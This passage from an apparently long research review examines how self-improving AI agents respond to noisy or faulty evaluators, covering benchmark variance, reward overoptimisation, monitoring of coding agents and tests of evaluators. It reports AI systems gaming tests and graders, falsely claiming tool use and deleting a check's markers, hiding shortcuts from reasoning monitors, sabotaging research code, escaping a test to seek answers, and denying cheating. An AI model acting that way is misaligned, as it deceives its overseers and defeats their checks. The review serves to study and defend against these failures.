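The number of runs per method needed to confirm a true lead of Δ points is

N = 2 (z_{1−α/2} + z_{1−β})² (τ² + σ²) / Δ²

For a 5% risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. A single run on Terminal-Bench has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so τ² + σ² is about 16.8. For the median lead of 3.4 points, this gives

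N = 2 × 2.80² × 16.8 / 3.4² ≈ 23

A lead of 1.2 points, the lower quartile in the nine papers, would take 181 runs. The other benchmarks need fewer:

| Benchmark | Runs to confirm a 3.4-point lead | The same, with many evaluations of each agent | How often one run per method finds the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
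| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

A random guess would pick the best of the four methods 25% of the time. Repeated evaluation helps most on Terminal-Bench, where most of the variance comes from evaluating the agent rather than from differences between runs. It also uses fewer tokens than repeating the whole search, which takes about 43 million per run on that benchmark.

### Whether the loop can find better candidates

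Evaluator noise would matter little if all the candidates were equally good. To test whether candidates differ, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skill documents from its attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then ran the agent 16 times with each document on each of ten other tasks. The success rate was 49.2% with a random document and an estimated 61.8% with the highest-scoring document for each task. Most of that increase comes from picking the highest of 100 noisy scores, since the same calculation gave 58.4% in simulations with equally good documents. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence of real differences between the documents.

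They also report that the best single document averaged 57.5% across the ten tasks, 8.3 points above the mean for all documents, but they don't apply a similar correction to this comparison. An average over 160 attempts has a standard error of up to 4 points, and the luckiest of 100 equally good documents would typically score 2.5 standard errors above the mean, or up to 10 points. Luck could explain most or all of the 8.3 points. Better candidates exist, but their proven advantage is small, so bolder proposals might help as much as better selection.

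A second experiment tested whether selectors could pick the better of two skill documents after seeing one attempt with each, or two attempts for the rules that GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite use. Zeng and colleagues used the remaining attempts to determine which document was better. Choosing by whether the attempt passed was right 49.7% of the time, and the GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite rules were right 48.6% of the time. Three kinds of language-model judge, which read the full record of an attempt, were right 45.4% to 49.0% of the time. By the formula for pairs, selection this close to 50% accuracy yields almost no gain.

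This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a single attempt with each document is weak evidence. If the agent succeeds at a task 50% of the time with one document and 60% with another, one attempt with each will identify the better document only 55% of the time. The methods also have more evidence in normal use, where they score candidates on 18 Terminal-Bench validation tasks. Judging by the measured noise, a candidate that is truly 3.4 points better would win such a comparison about 64% of the time.

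Zeng and colleagues' check of complete runs is therefore more convincing. They re-evaluated every version of the agent that SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA had produced in eight runs each with two models, testing each version up to eight times on the same validation tasks. The scores recorded during the search had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but in the new evaluations the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points, so the recorded gains came mostly from lucky scores. Although all runs had started from the same agent, the true quality of the final agents had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points.

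These tests of candidates cover only Terminal-Bench, and no part of the study updates the model's weights. Noise may have a different effect in weight training, because each update combines many noisy scores.

### Where the largest gains came from

Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points, which even a noisy evaluation can detect. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks. They searched the evolved prompts and skills for the instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain, then added only that instruction to the original agent. Across 27 model-benchmark pairs with gains above 3 points, this instruction, usually one sentence, recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

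Most of these rules took advantage of a fault in the evaluation. Nobody had to intend this, since the loop kept whatever raised the score. Zeng and colleagues then repaired the faulty evaluations, either by restoring the official procedure or by grading answers by their meaning instead of their exact wording. The median gain of the same evolved prompts and skills fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The following gains, in points, are for GPT-5.6 Luna:

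| Benchmark | Fault in the evaluation | Full method | One rule | Full method after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Formulas count as empty cells | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Only a bare whole number counts as an answer | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One answer option is correct whenever it appears | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | The instruction to give only the value is missing | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
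| HotpotQA | Correct answers in different words fail | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

On LiveMathematicianBench, the single rule worked poorly because the models often ignored it. The evolved skill gave them a reason to choose the suspicious option and repeated the advice just before the final answer.

SpreadsheetBench provides some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the same rule, writing values instead of formulas, raised scores by different amounts under the faulty and repaired graders. Under the faulty grader, the rule gained about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano discovered it. After the repair, it still gained about 6 points, because the new grader could not calculate some formulas. But 6 points is only two or three tasks in a validation set of 39, and 2 of 12 newly evolved skills kept the rule.

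Not every large gain came from a fault in the grader. On HotpotQA, GEPA found better ways to search for supporting articles. On ALFWorld, two harness methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models, mainly because the starting agent remembered only its last two steps. Changing only this setting gained 29 points in one run. A loop can find a real improvement if one change helps with most tasks. The audit does not prove that the rest of an evolved prompt is worthless, since the researchers chose each rule after reading the prompts.

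### Lowering the noise

Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise in 16 runs of SkillOpt-Lite by scoring each candidate on the average of 16 validation attempts per task instead of one. The average final score on test tasks rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, a mediocre candidate would sometimes get a lucky score of around 80%, which no later candidate could beat. The experiment supports the hypothesis directly because it changed only the measurement, but they reported no margin of error, and the method needed 16 times as many validation attempts.

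Part of the noise comes from the computers that run the tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different memory and processor limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Under strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, such as a brief spike in memory use, compared with 0.5% without limits. Allowing three times the recommended resources removed most of these errors without significantly changing the score. With even more resources, the agent could also use methods that need a lot of memory, which made the benchmark easier.

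A new version of a self-improving agent can appear better than the version it replaces because it ran on less busy machines. Testing both versions at the same time and with the same limits avoids this problem. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the settings are known to match. Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows Anthropic's method for setting resource limits and gives every task eight hours, so the strongest models rarely run out of time.

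Faults that affect all agents alike do less harm to rankings. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.958). Successive versions of one agent differ much less in score than 19 different agents do, so a few faulty tasks could still change which version scores highest.

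Another remedy is to require stronger evidence before keeping a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each decision as a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the method counts only the tasks that exactly one version solves. An evidence score starts at 1. Each win for the new version multiplies it by 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.5. The loop keeps the change if the score reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one early loss. If the new version is no better, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the loop checks.

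ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models with prompts that changed over many rounds. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any change that raised the score kept 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% did not help. PACE kept almost none. With these multipliers, though, the evidence tends to grow only if the new version wins more than about 63% of the disagreements, so PACE will reject many small improvements. The 5% limit on keeping a useless change applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could still keep about five.

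Zeng and colleagues suggest measuring the agent's behaviour as well as its results, for example whether it can see the error messages when it checks its own work. This measure's variance was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of the pass-or-fail result. Low variance is useful only if the measure responds to real improvement, and an agent that checks its work more carefully may not solve more tasks. They also recommend testing the proposer and the selector separately, because differences between individual components may be easier to detect than differences between complete methods.

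Some evaluators have little of this noise. A program that sorts numbers or controls a simulation can get the same score on every test, and repeating the test takes little compute. Searches that improve such programs have made steady progress, which fits the hypothesis, although Zeng and colleagues did not test these searches.

### Lost tasks and other obstacles

An average score can rise while an agent loses some of its abilities. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four methods, including GEPA and hyperagents, to evolve 16 agents for banking tasks and Terminal-Bench, and gave each agent eight attempts at every task. Average success rose for 11 of the 16 agents, and average success on held-out tasks rose for 10 of the 16. But every agent gained some tasks that the starting agent had never solved in eight attempts and lost others that the starting agent had solved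 at least once. One hyperagent's average rose by 5.2 points while it gained 13 tasks and lost 10.

Some of these changes are noise. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so two such evaluations of the same agent would give different results on that task almost half the time. Large changes are more reliable. Attempts at tasks with large drops in success showed specific faults, such as wrong details or stopping too early.

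Wang and colleagues' results on selection are more mixed than those of Zeng and colleagues. They tested how often the methods' own selection rules would pick, out of four agents, the one whose modified versions improved most. Random choice would pick that agent 25% of the time. The rules picked it 56% to 60% of the time on Terminal-Bench, but only 9% to 18% of the time on banking tasks. Each combination of benchmark and harness had only one group of four agents, so chance may explain part of the difference.

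Stricter rules for keeping candidates can also reject good ones. Wang and colleagues tried a rule that required a higher average score and allowed only small losses on individual tasks. It reduced false passes but increased false fails, keeping the best candidate in 6 of 16 sets, while the original rules kept it in 15.

Modifying one of the four methods based on these findings gave it the highest average in all four settings. It led the next-best method by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, with one run per setting, which is far too little evidence to rank them. Its lead of 3.8 to 10.0 points over the original method is better evidence that the changes helped.

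Other researchers attribute poor results to the agent's limited ability to use what it has learned. *Disentangling Agent Self-Evolution* reports that the quality of harness edits depends little on the strength of the model that writes them, and treats benefiting from those edits as a separate skill. If that skill is weak, even a perfect evaluator will have few real improvements to select.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* that correct verdicts are not always enough for reliable improvement. They tested two memory methods on web-browsing tasks and gave the system that wrote the memories the true outcome of each attempt. The spread between runs still increased in 17 of 24 comparisons, though three runs per comparison give only a rough estimate. ReasoningBank raised the agent's success rate by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points when tasks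 came in the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easier tasks, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the order was random.

One cause was that the memories often recommended using an application's API, but the agent could only operate a web browser. Ye and colleagues recovered 31% of the loss by adding detailed rubrics, feedback from the environment and a clearer description of what the agent could do.

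## When the agent learns to satisfy the evaluator instead of the task

An agent games its evaluator when it raises its score without doing the task better. Most papers call this reward hacking. The bug agent does this when it returns a fixed value for the one date in its tests, and most of the one-sentence rules in Zeng and colleagues' audit exploited a faulty grader.

### Why training finds the evaluator's mistakes

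Suppose the score of attempt y is its true quality q plus the evaluator's error e:

r(y) = q(y) + e(y)

Policy-gradient training follows the gradient of the average score, which now has two parts:

∇E[r] = ∇E[q] + ∇E[e]

If the evaluator's error is random, it has the same average for every attempt. Changing the agent's weights therefore can't raise the expected error, E[e], so the gradient of E[e] is zero and, over many attempts, training improves true quality. But if the error depends on something the agent controls, such as a report's length, the gradient is not zero, and training pushes the agent toward work the evaluator overrates as well as toward better work. Adding more attempts averages out random error but makes this systematic error easier to learn.

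Methods that select prompts or code have the same problem, since a candidate that exploits a fault in the evaluator scores well no matter how often the developer reruns the evaluation.

Ordinary variation between attempts is enough to produce solutions that an evaluator overrates, and selection can then favor them. Reddy M and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 32 solutions to each of a set of programming problems, then had the same model judge them without running them. For the most overrated solution to each problem, the judge's score exceeded the real test result by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge did not overrate solutions from a model that had been told to mislead it, mainly because most of that code was correct.

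An agent that edits its own code may also be able to change the information its evaluator receives. In a case reported in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, agents sometimes claimed to have used tools they had not used, so the researchers ran a search that scored agents on avoiding such false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the check relied on, but the underlying problem remained.

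### The overoptimisation curve

The classic measurement of this effect comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published at a conference in 2023. They optimised a language model against a learned reward model, and measured true quality with a second, fixed reward model that stood in for human annotators. The score from the first model kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, their formula for the change in true quality is

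R(d) = d (α − β log d), with d = √KL

KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and d is its square root. α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The slope of the curve, α − β − β log d, reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where quality peaks. Quality returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), e times as far. Training to about 7.4 times the peak's KL therefore loses the whole gain, if the formula holds that far.

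Developers cannot look up a safe KL value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, because some changes to a model increase KL without affecting the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that earlier researchers often took the reward model as given, without examining how much optimisation its preference data could support.

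The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4 comparisons, with methods such as DPO. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so the models were probably exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the curve with GRPO, using real tests to measure quality. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to write short Python programs for 400 steps. The evaluator was a deliberately simple statistical model that used the look of the code to predict whether it would pass. In one run, this evaluator stayed fixed. In two others, they refitted it every 25 steps to verdicts on 10% of the recent attempts. The verdicts came from a language-model judge in one of these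 runs and from the real tests in the other. A fourth run used the real tests as the reward throughout.

| Reward | Final score from the evaluator | Final result on real tests | Best result during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluator | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted to a judge's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted to real test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Real tests on every attempt | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

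With the fixed evaluator, the model ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens that scored well but almost never worked. The run with real tests also finished about a third below its best result, although it had no false score to exploit, so some of the decline in every run must have another cause, such as unstable training. The study has only one run of each kind, but the gap between 0.063 and 0.397 is large enough to suggest that the fixed evaluator caused most of the decline in its run.

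This decline does not always occur. When Reddy M and Karmakar used a weak evaluator to pick from a small set of artificial programs, the true quality of its choice peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell. In a richer set of programs, quality levelled off with a weak evaluator and was still rising at 4,096 candidates with a stronger one. In tests with real judges, the quality of a weaker judge's choice fell from 84% to 73% of the best available as the number of solutions rose from 2 to 32. With a stronger judge it went from 86% to 82%, which was not a significant change. A good evaluator may therefore remain reliable under the amount of optimisation that a developer actually uses.

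### Monitoring coding agents

The Qwen team found agents gaming the tests while training them on software tasks. The tests check only the finished program, so an agent can pass whether it repaired the fault or obtained the fix some other way. *The Verification Horizon* separates shortcuts that the task's environment leaves open from those that require the agent to search for information. The team had already closed many of the first kind, and in a review of training attempts, those in which the agent tried one passed less often than the average of 60%. Agents found the finished solution elsewhere in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those attempts passed.

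These are only associations, so they don't prove that the shortcut was useless. An agent may turn to a shortcut because it is stuck, in which case the low pass rates would partly reflect harder tasks.

The team then added a monitor to the training. It checks the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits, against a list of suspicious patterns. Any match reduces the attempt's reward. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent inspects a sample of new attempts, especially ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any recurring shortcut to the list.

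The following results are percentages of all attempts. An exploited pass is one that also triggers the monitor, and a clean pass is one that does not:

| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | Exploited passes, no monitor | Exploited passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 | 64.98 | 41.35 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 | 66.33 | 23.76 | 0.84 |
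| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43 | 50.27 | 20.61 | 0.13 |
| **Average** | **40.22** | **60.53** | **28.57** | **0.56** |

Counting both clean and exploited passes, the average pass rate fell from 68.8% without the monitor to 61.1% with it. A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor, although about two-fifths of its passes were exploited. Late in that agent's training, clean passes dropped sharply while the overall pass rate could still rise, a pattern similar to the overoptimisation curve.

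In the introduction, the team credits these results to both the monitor and the judge that filters out faulty tasks, but the comparison varied only the monitor. The same monitor also supplied the penalties and counted the exploited passes, so a pass that used a shortcut missing from its list would count as clean. The increase in clean passes probably also exaggerates the gain in ability, because some agents that took a shortcut could have solved the task without it, but their passes don't count as clean. An independent review of the passes would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

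### Training on written reasoning

A monitor can also read what an agent writes while it reasons. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that this can detect gaming far better than watching only actions and results, even when the monitor is a weaker model than the agent. Building the monitor into the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents, at least under light optimisation.

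But training on a model's written reasoning can also teach it not to mention its shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During a training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the evaluator could not see the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts hardly changed, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

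If those signs give a fair count of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The model admitted to about 80 of the 126, compared with 89 of the original 100, and was silent about the other 46, compared with 11. The number of admitted shortcuts therefore fell by only about a tenth, far less than the model's use of the related terms. This was one small run outside Google's production models, and the sizes of these changes may not carry over to other runs.

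The Qwen team's monitor carries less of this risk because it penalises recorded actions. Training could still favour actions that the monitor doesn't recognise, so the team has to keep extending the list.

### Whether gaming spreads

Several experiments suggest that learning to game one evaluator can affect an agent's behavior beyond that task. Hubinger and colleagues (2025), of Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research, gave a pretrained model information about ways to game rewards and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to game these environments. It also began to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and pretend to agree with its training, and it tried to sabotage the research project's code.

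Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, which would have falsely reassured a developer about its behaviour as an agent. Training prompts that presented gaming as acceptable worked better. The model still learned to game, but the other bad behaviour did not appear. Strict instructions against gaming made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it is rewarded for breaking one, but learns only the shortcut when gaming is allowed.

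*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes a simpler test, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models on examples of gaming that did little harm. On tasks where gaming would do serious harm, the rate of successful gaming rose from 28% to 78%. After fine-tuning on tasks without oversight, the rate of gaming rose from 23% to 50% on tasks where gaming required evading oversight. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the models may have learned the format of the tasks as much as a general tendency to game them.

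Both experiments taught gaming deliberately, and neither measures how often it spreads in normal training. InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. Even a small chance of this matters for a self-improving agent, because each version inherits whatever the last one learned.

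### What the remedies achieve

Hidden tests stop an agent from fitting its work to the tests it can see. They take little effort to use when a project already has enough tests to hold some back. In the Qwen team's review, agents tailored their patches to visible tests in 30% of attempts, and those attempts passed about eight percentage points less often than average. This is only indirect evidence that hidden tests help, because none of these studies compared hidden with visible tests directly. Hidden tests also cannot catch an agent that copies a correct solution, since the copy passes every test.

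A second evaluator helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose two evaluators each pass 10% of bad patches and reject 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent and a patch must pass both, only 1% of bad patches get through, but 19% of good ones fail. If the evaluators share a blind spot, the second adds almost no protection against patches that exploit it. Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment is consistent with this. Refitting to a judge's verdicts preserved some of the model's ability, but the judge's scores differed from the real test results by an average of 0.32. Refitting to real results worked better, retaining 86% of full testing's final performance with about a tenth of the test runs.

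The easiest remedy is to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early or by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. In the run with the fixed evaluator, stopping at the right moment would have kept the test result at about 0.62 instead of 0.06. But the evaluator's score kept rising, so the developer would have needed real test results for a sample of attempts to know when to stop. All four runs included a small KL penalty for moving away from the starting point, and it did not prevent the collapse. A stronger penalty might have prevented it, but would have sacrificed some real improvement.

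Monitoring has the largest measured effect on coding agents, but it also requires a team to keep reviewing new attempts. Its value as a deterrent depends on the task. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can favour breaking a rule whenever this brings more reward on average, after penalties, than keeping it. In the simplest case, a pass is worth 1, an honest attempt passes with probability h, a shortcut passes with probability s, and the monitor catches the shortcut with probability m and imposes a penalty c. The shortcut then pays if

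s − mc > h

Using the Qwen team's pass rates as a rough guide, with s = 0.72, h = 0.60 and c = 1, a monitor has to catch more than about 12% of shortcuts to make their expected reward lower than that of honest attempts. On a task that the agent never solves honestly, h is 0 and the monitor has to catch more than 72%. Deterrence is therefore weakest on the hardest tasks, and removing tasks that nobody can solve as written should reduce gaming as well as save computation.

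These remedies address different faults, so a coding agent would benefit from both hidden tests and a monitor. Fewer remedies are available for the wood-stove agent because no tests exist for its task. A monitor can check whether it opened the sources it cites, but only trusted readers could discover that its judge had begun to reward fluent writing with little substance.

### Whether gaming is inevitable

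The Qwen team calls gaming an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. Its agents kept finding new shortcuts after the team had closed the known ones, and no evaluator of open-ended work is perfect. Baum similarly argues that better monitors help but do not remove the incentive to cheat, and that further training can make an agent better at evading them. Events in 2026 give this view some support. InternetUA reported that in July OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In the same month, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

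Some current models game the system at very low rates. The safety company Gray Swan ran agents repeatedly through each of 25 scenarios across 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA gives a rate of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan's definition is broad and includes, for example, an agent that freed disk space by deleting a file another team was using. Even so, such a wide gap between models suggests that a model can be capable without gaming the system often.

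The two positions are compatible, because one concerns unlimited optimisation against a fixed evaluator and the other finished models in a fixed set of scenarios. The Qwen team's own rate of 0.56% shows that a developer can keep known forms of gaming rare during training. But a self-improving agent keeps its best-scoring attempt rather than a typical one. If 0.8% of candidates gamed the evaluator and these outscored all the honest ones, a loop that kept the best of 100 would choose a gamed candidate 55% of the time. A rate that is harmless in daily use can therefore be far too high when an agent selects from many candidates. The developer can reduce this risk with modest effort by having a person or an independent evaluator examine the few candidates that the loop is about to keep.

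## Testing an evaluator before learning from it

A bad evaluator is much easier to replace before an agent has learned from it than afterwards. The usual test measures the average agreement between the evaluator's verdicts and human ratings. That figure depends on whose ratings the developer uses, and even high agreement doesn't show that the evaluator can correctly make the choices the agent will learn from.

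### What average agreement leaves out

SummEval is a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers rated separately. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a Qwen model score the same summaries on four qualities, including coherence. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

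Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on which of 16 systems had written the summary. Such ratings cannot be used to tell which version of an agent writes better summaries, however consistent they are. It is unknown why the crowdworkers' ratings differed from the experts', since the groups differed in expertise and the experts also rated in two rounds, seeing each other's scores before the second.

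A judge can also agree fairly well with trusted ratings overall and still choose poorly among answers to the same question. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat questions. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but picking its highest-scored answer to each question achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

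GPT-5 and the reference agreed mostly about which questions were hard, because both gave low scores to every answer to some questions. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between their scores was 0.27, and GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Agreement about question difficulty would not help GRPO, because it subtracts the average score for each question.

On 7,000 pairs of answers, comparing the two directly raised the share of the possible improvement that GPT-5 achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier, and Landesberg did not always find an advantage when the judge had to choose among four answers. Lv and colleagues found no advantage for direct comparison when judging research reports, so a developer should test both methods on the agent's own task.

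### Accuracy and improvement

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, consider an agent that keeps trying until the evaluator accepts an attempt. With enough attempts, the agent's final accuracy equals the evaluator's precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The improvement is therefore

gain = precision − the agent's original accuracy

Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time. Evaluator A passes 95% of good attempts and 40% of bad ones, while evaluator B passes 60% of good attempts and 5% of bad ones:

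| | Verdicts that are right | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 81% | 78% | 18 points |
| Evaluator B | 74% | 95% | 35 points |

Evaluator B is less accurate but helps almost twice as much. Both evaluators have a J of 0.55, so they would be equally good at choosing between two attempts. B's many false fails do little harm here because the agent can try again.

In tests with twelve models, this formula predicted the actual gains well when the agent had up to ten attempts. The full study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks with definite answers. The gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. These results support the common advice to use a checker from another family, at least for tasks with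 definite answers.

Accuracy on a standard test is also a poor predictor of how useful an evaluator will be for training a model's weights. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares evaluators by how much they improved the language models trained on their scores. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test for such evaluators, correlated negatively with this improvement. Accuracy on questions from the training set predicted it much better.

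*R-Align* (2026) likewise found that a judge's accuracy only weakly predicted the trained models' performance. A stricter score, which also considers whether the judge's written reasons are sound, correlated at 0.947 with performance on one benchmark. The comparison included judges from the paper's own method, which aims to improve those reasons, so the correlation may be weaker for other judges.

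### Damaging one property at a time

Xu and colleagues test evaluators without any human ratings. Their method, Unified Co-Evolution (UCoE), dates from October 2026. A language model writes several candidate evaluators, each a short program that combines scores on separate criteria. UCoE then tests them on pairs of responses:

1. The agent answers a practice question that is not among its later tasks.
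2. A program makes a copy of the answer and damages one property.
3. The candidate evaluator scores both versions without knowing which one is damaged. It succeeds if the original scores more than 0.01 higher, so a tie counts as a failure.

Three kinds of damage apply to most tasks. In the wood-stove report, for example, the program might delete the two most informative sentences, insert a claim that an outside review reached the opposite conclusion, or put an irrelevant passage at the start. UCoE finds more kinds by comparing the agent's answers with a larger model's. It keeps a difference only if it appears in at least three questions and a single edit can reproduce it.

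Nobody has to label these pairs because the program records which version it damaged. However, the test works only if the edit makes the answer clearly worse in the intended way. In one published example, the original answer was a function that removes repeated items from a list. Deleting the sample input and output left the evaluator's score at 0.90, which counted as a failure, although the answer was hardly worse without them. Inserting an unsupported claim lowered the score to 0.03, but that copy also seems to have lost the code, which may explain much of the drop.

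### Choosing by the weakest family

Let p_j be the share of pairs in family j for which an evaluator prefers the original. Its centred accuracy, 2p_j − 1, is its J for that family. UCoE selects the evaluator with the highest driving capacity, which is a quarter of its lowest centred accuracy:

C = ¼ min_j (2p_j − 1)

The following evaluators show how this differs from choosing the best average:

| | Missing content | Irrelevant material | Unsupported claims | Mean | Driving capacity |
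|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 95% | 90% | 55% | 80% | 0.025 |
| Evaluator B | 75% | 72% | 70% | 72% | 0.10 |

UCoE would choose B. The factor of a quarter doesn't affect the choice, but it makes C equal to the covariance, in the weakest family, between whether the evaluator prefers a version picked at random from each pair and whether that version is undamaged.

Xu and colleagues prove that an evaluator's accuracy on any mixture of the tested families is at least ½ + 2C. This guarantees 55% for A and 70% for B, even if every pair comes from the weakest family. But B is less accurate than A on many ordinary mixtures. If the other faults are split evenly between missing content and irrelevant material, B does better only when unsupported claims make up more than 56% of all faults.

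Choosing B can still make sense for a self-improving agent. An agent that learns from A will mostly correct the faults A detects, so unsupported claims will make up a growing share of the faults that remain. B is more likely than A to stay useful as this happens.

The guarantee covers changes in how common each tested fault is. It doesn't cover subtler versions of those faults or untested ones, such as a sound argument that answers the wrong question. It also assumes the accuracies are known exactly. On one benchmark, UCoE selected evaluators using 24 pairs for each of the three general families, so a measured accuracy of 70% had a standard error of about nine points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on this error are too wide to be informative with so few pairs.

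### What UCoE achieved

UCoE uses the chosen evaluator to guide one repair of each draft and to decide whether to keep the repair. Xu and colleagues compared the resulting answers with the same model's direct answers, counting ties as half a win, so a 50% win rate means no difference. Across six benchmarks of open-ended tasks, UCoE's win rate averaged 59.00% with Qwen3-8B and 57.19% with the larger Qwen3.8-27B. With Qwen3-8B, repairs guided by an untested general judge won only 48.0%, so they did slightly more harm than good.

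Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, rather than people, judged these comparisons. It belongs to the same model family as the agents and the evaluator's scoring model. For the larger agent, it also wrote the answers from which UCoE derived its benchmark-specific criteria, so learning from those criteria could have made the agent write more like its judge. But GPT-4.1, from another family, also gave UCoE higher scores than direct answers on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

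On three benchmarks with checkable answers, which don't need a judge, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 36.06% to 38.48%. It followed instructions correctly on 7 more of 150 tasks and solved 10 more of 382 mathematics problems, while its score on 148 programming tasks did not change. These gains are encouraging but small enough that chance could explain much of them.

Removing one part of UCoE at a time on Arena-Hard shows where the improvement came from:

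| Version | Preference over direct answers |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.30% |
| No repair of the current answer | 50.80% |
| Initial evaluator chosen at random | 56.70% |
| Evaluator never updated | 56.60% |
| No new lessons in memory | 56.70% |

Most of the gain came from repairing the current answer. The other parts each contributed about 1.6 points, but these contributions are uncertain because the full method's 95% interval runs from 57.0% to 59.8%. In the Arena-Hard run that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, only one of the two initial evaluators was a valid program, so the contrast tests could not affect which evaluator was used at the start.

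### Updating the evaluator

UCoE reconsiders its evaluator at set points, such as after 128 and 256 tasks. A language model reads a summary of which criteria most often scored lowest and how many repairs the evaluator accepted, then proposes a new version. The new version replaces the old one only if it
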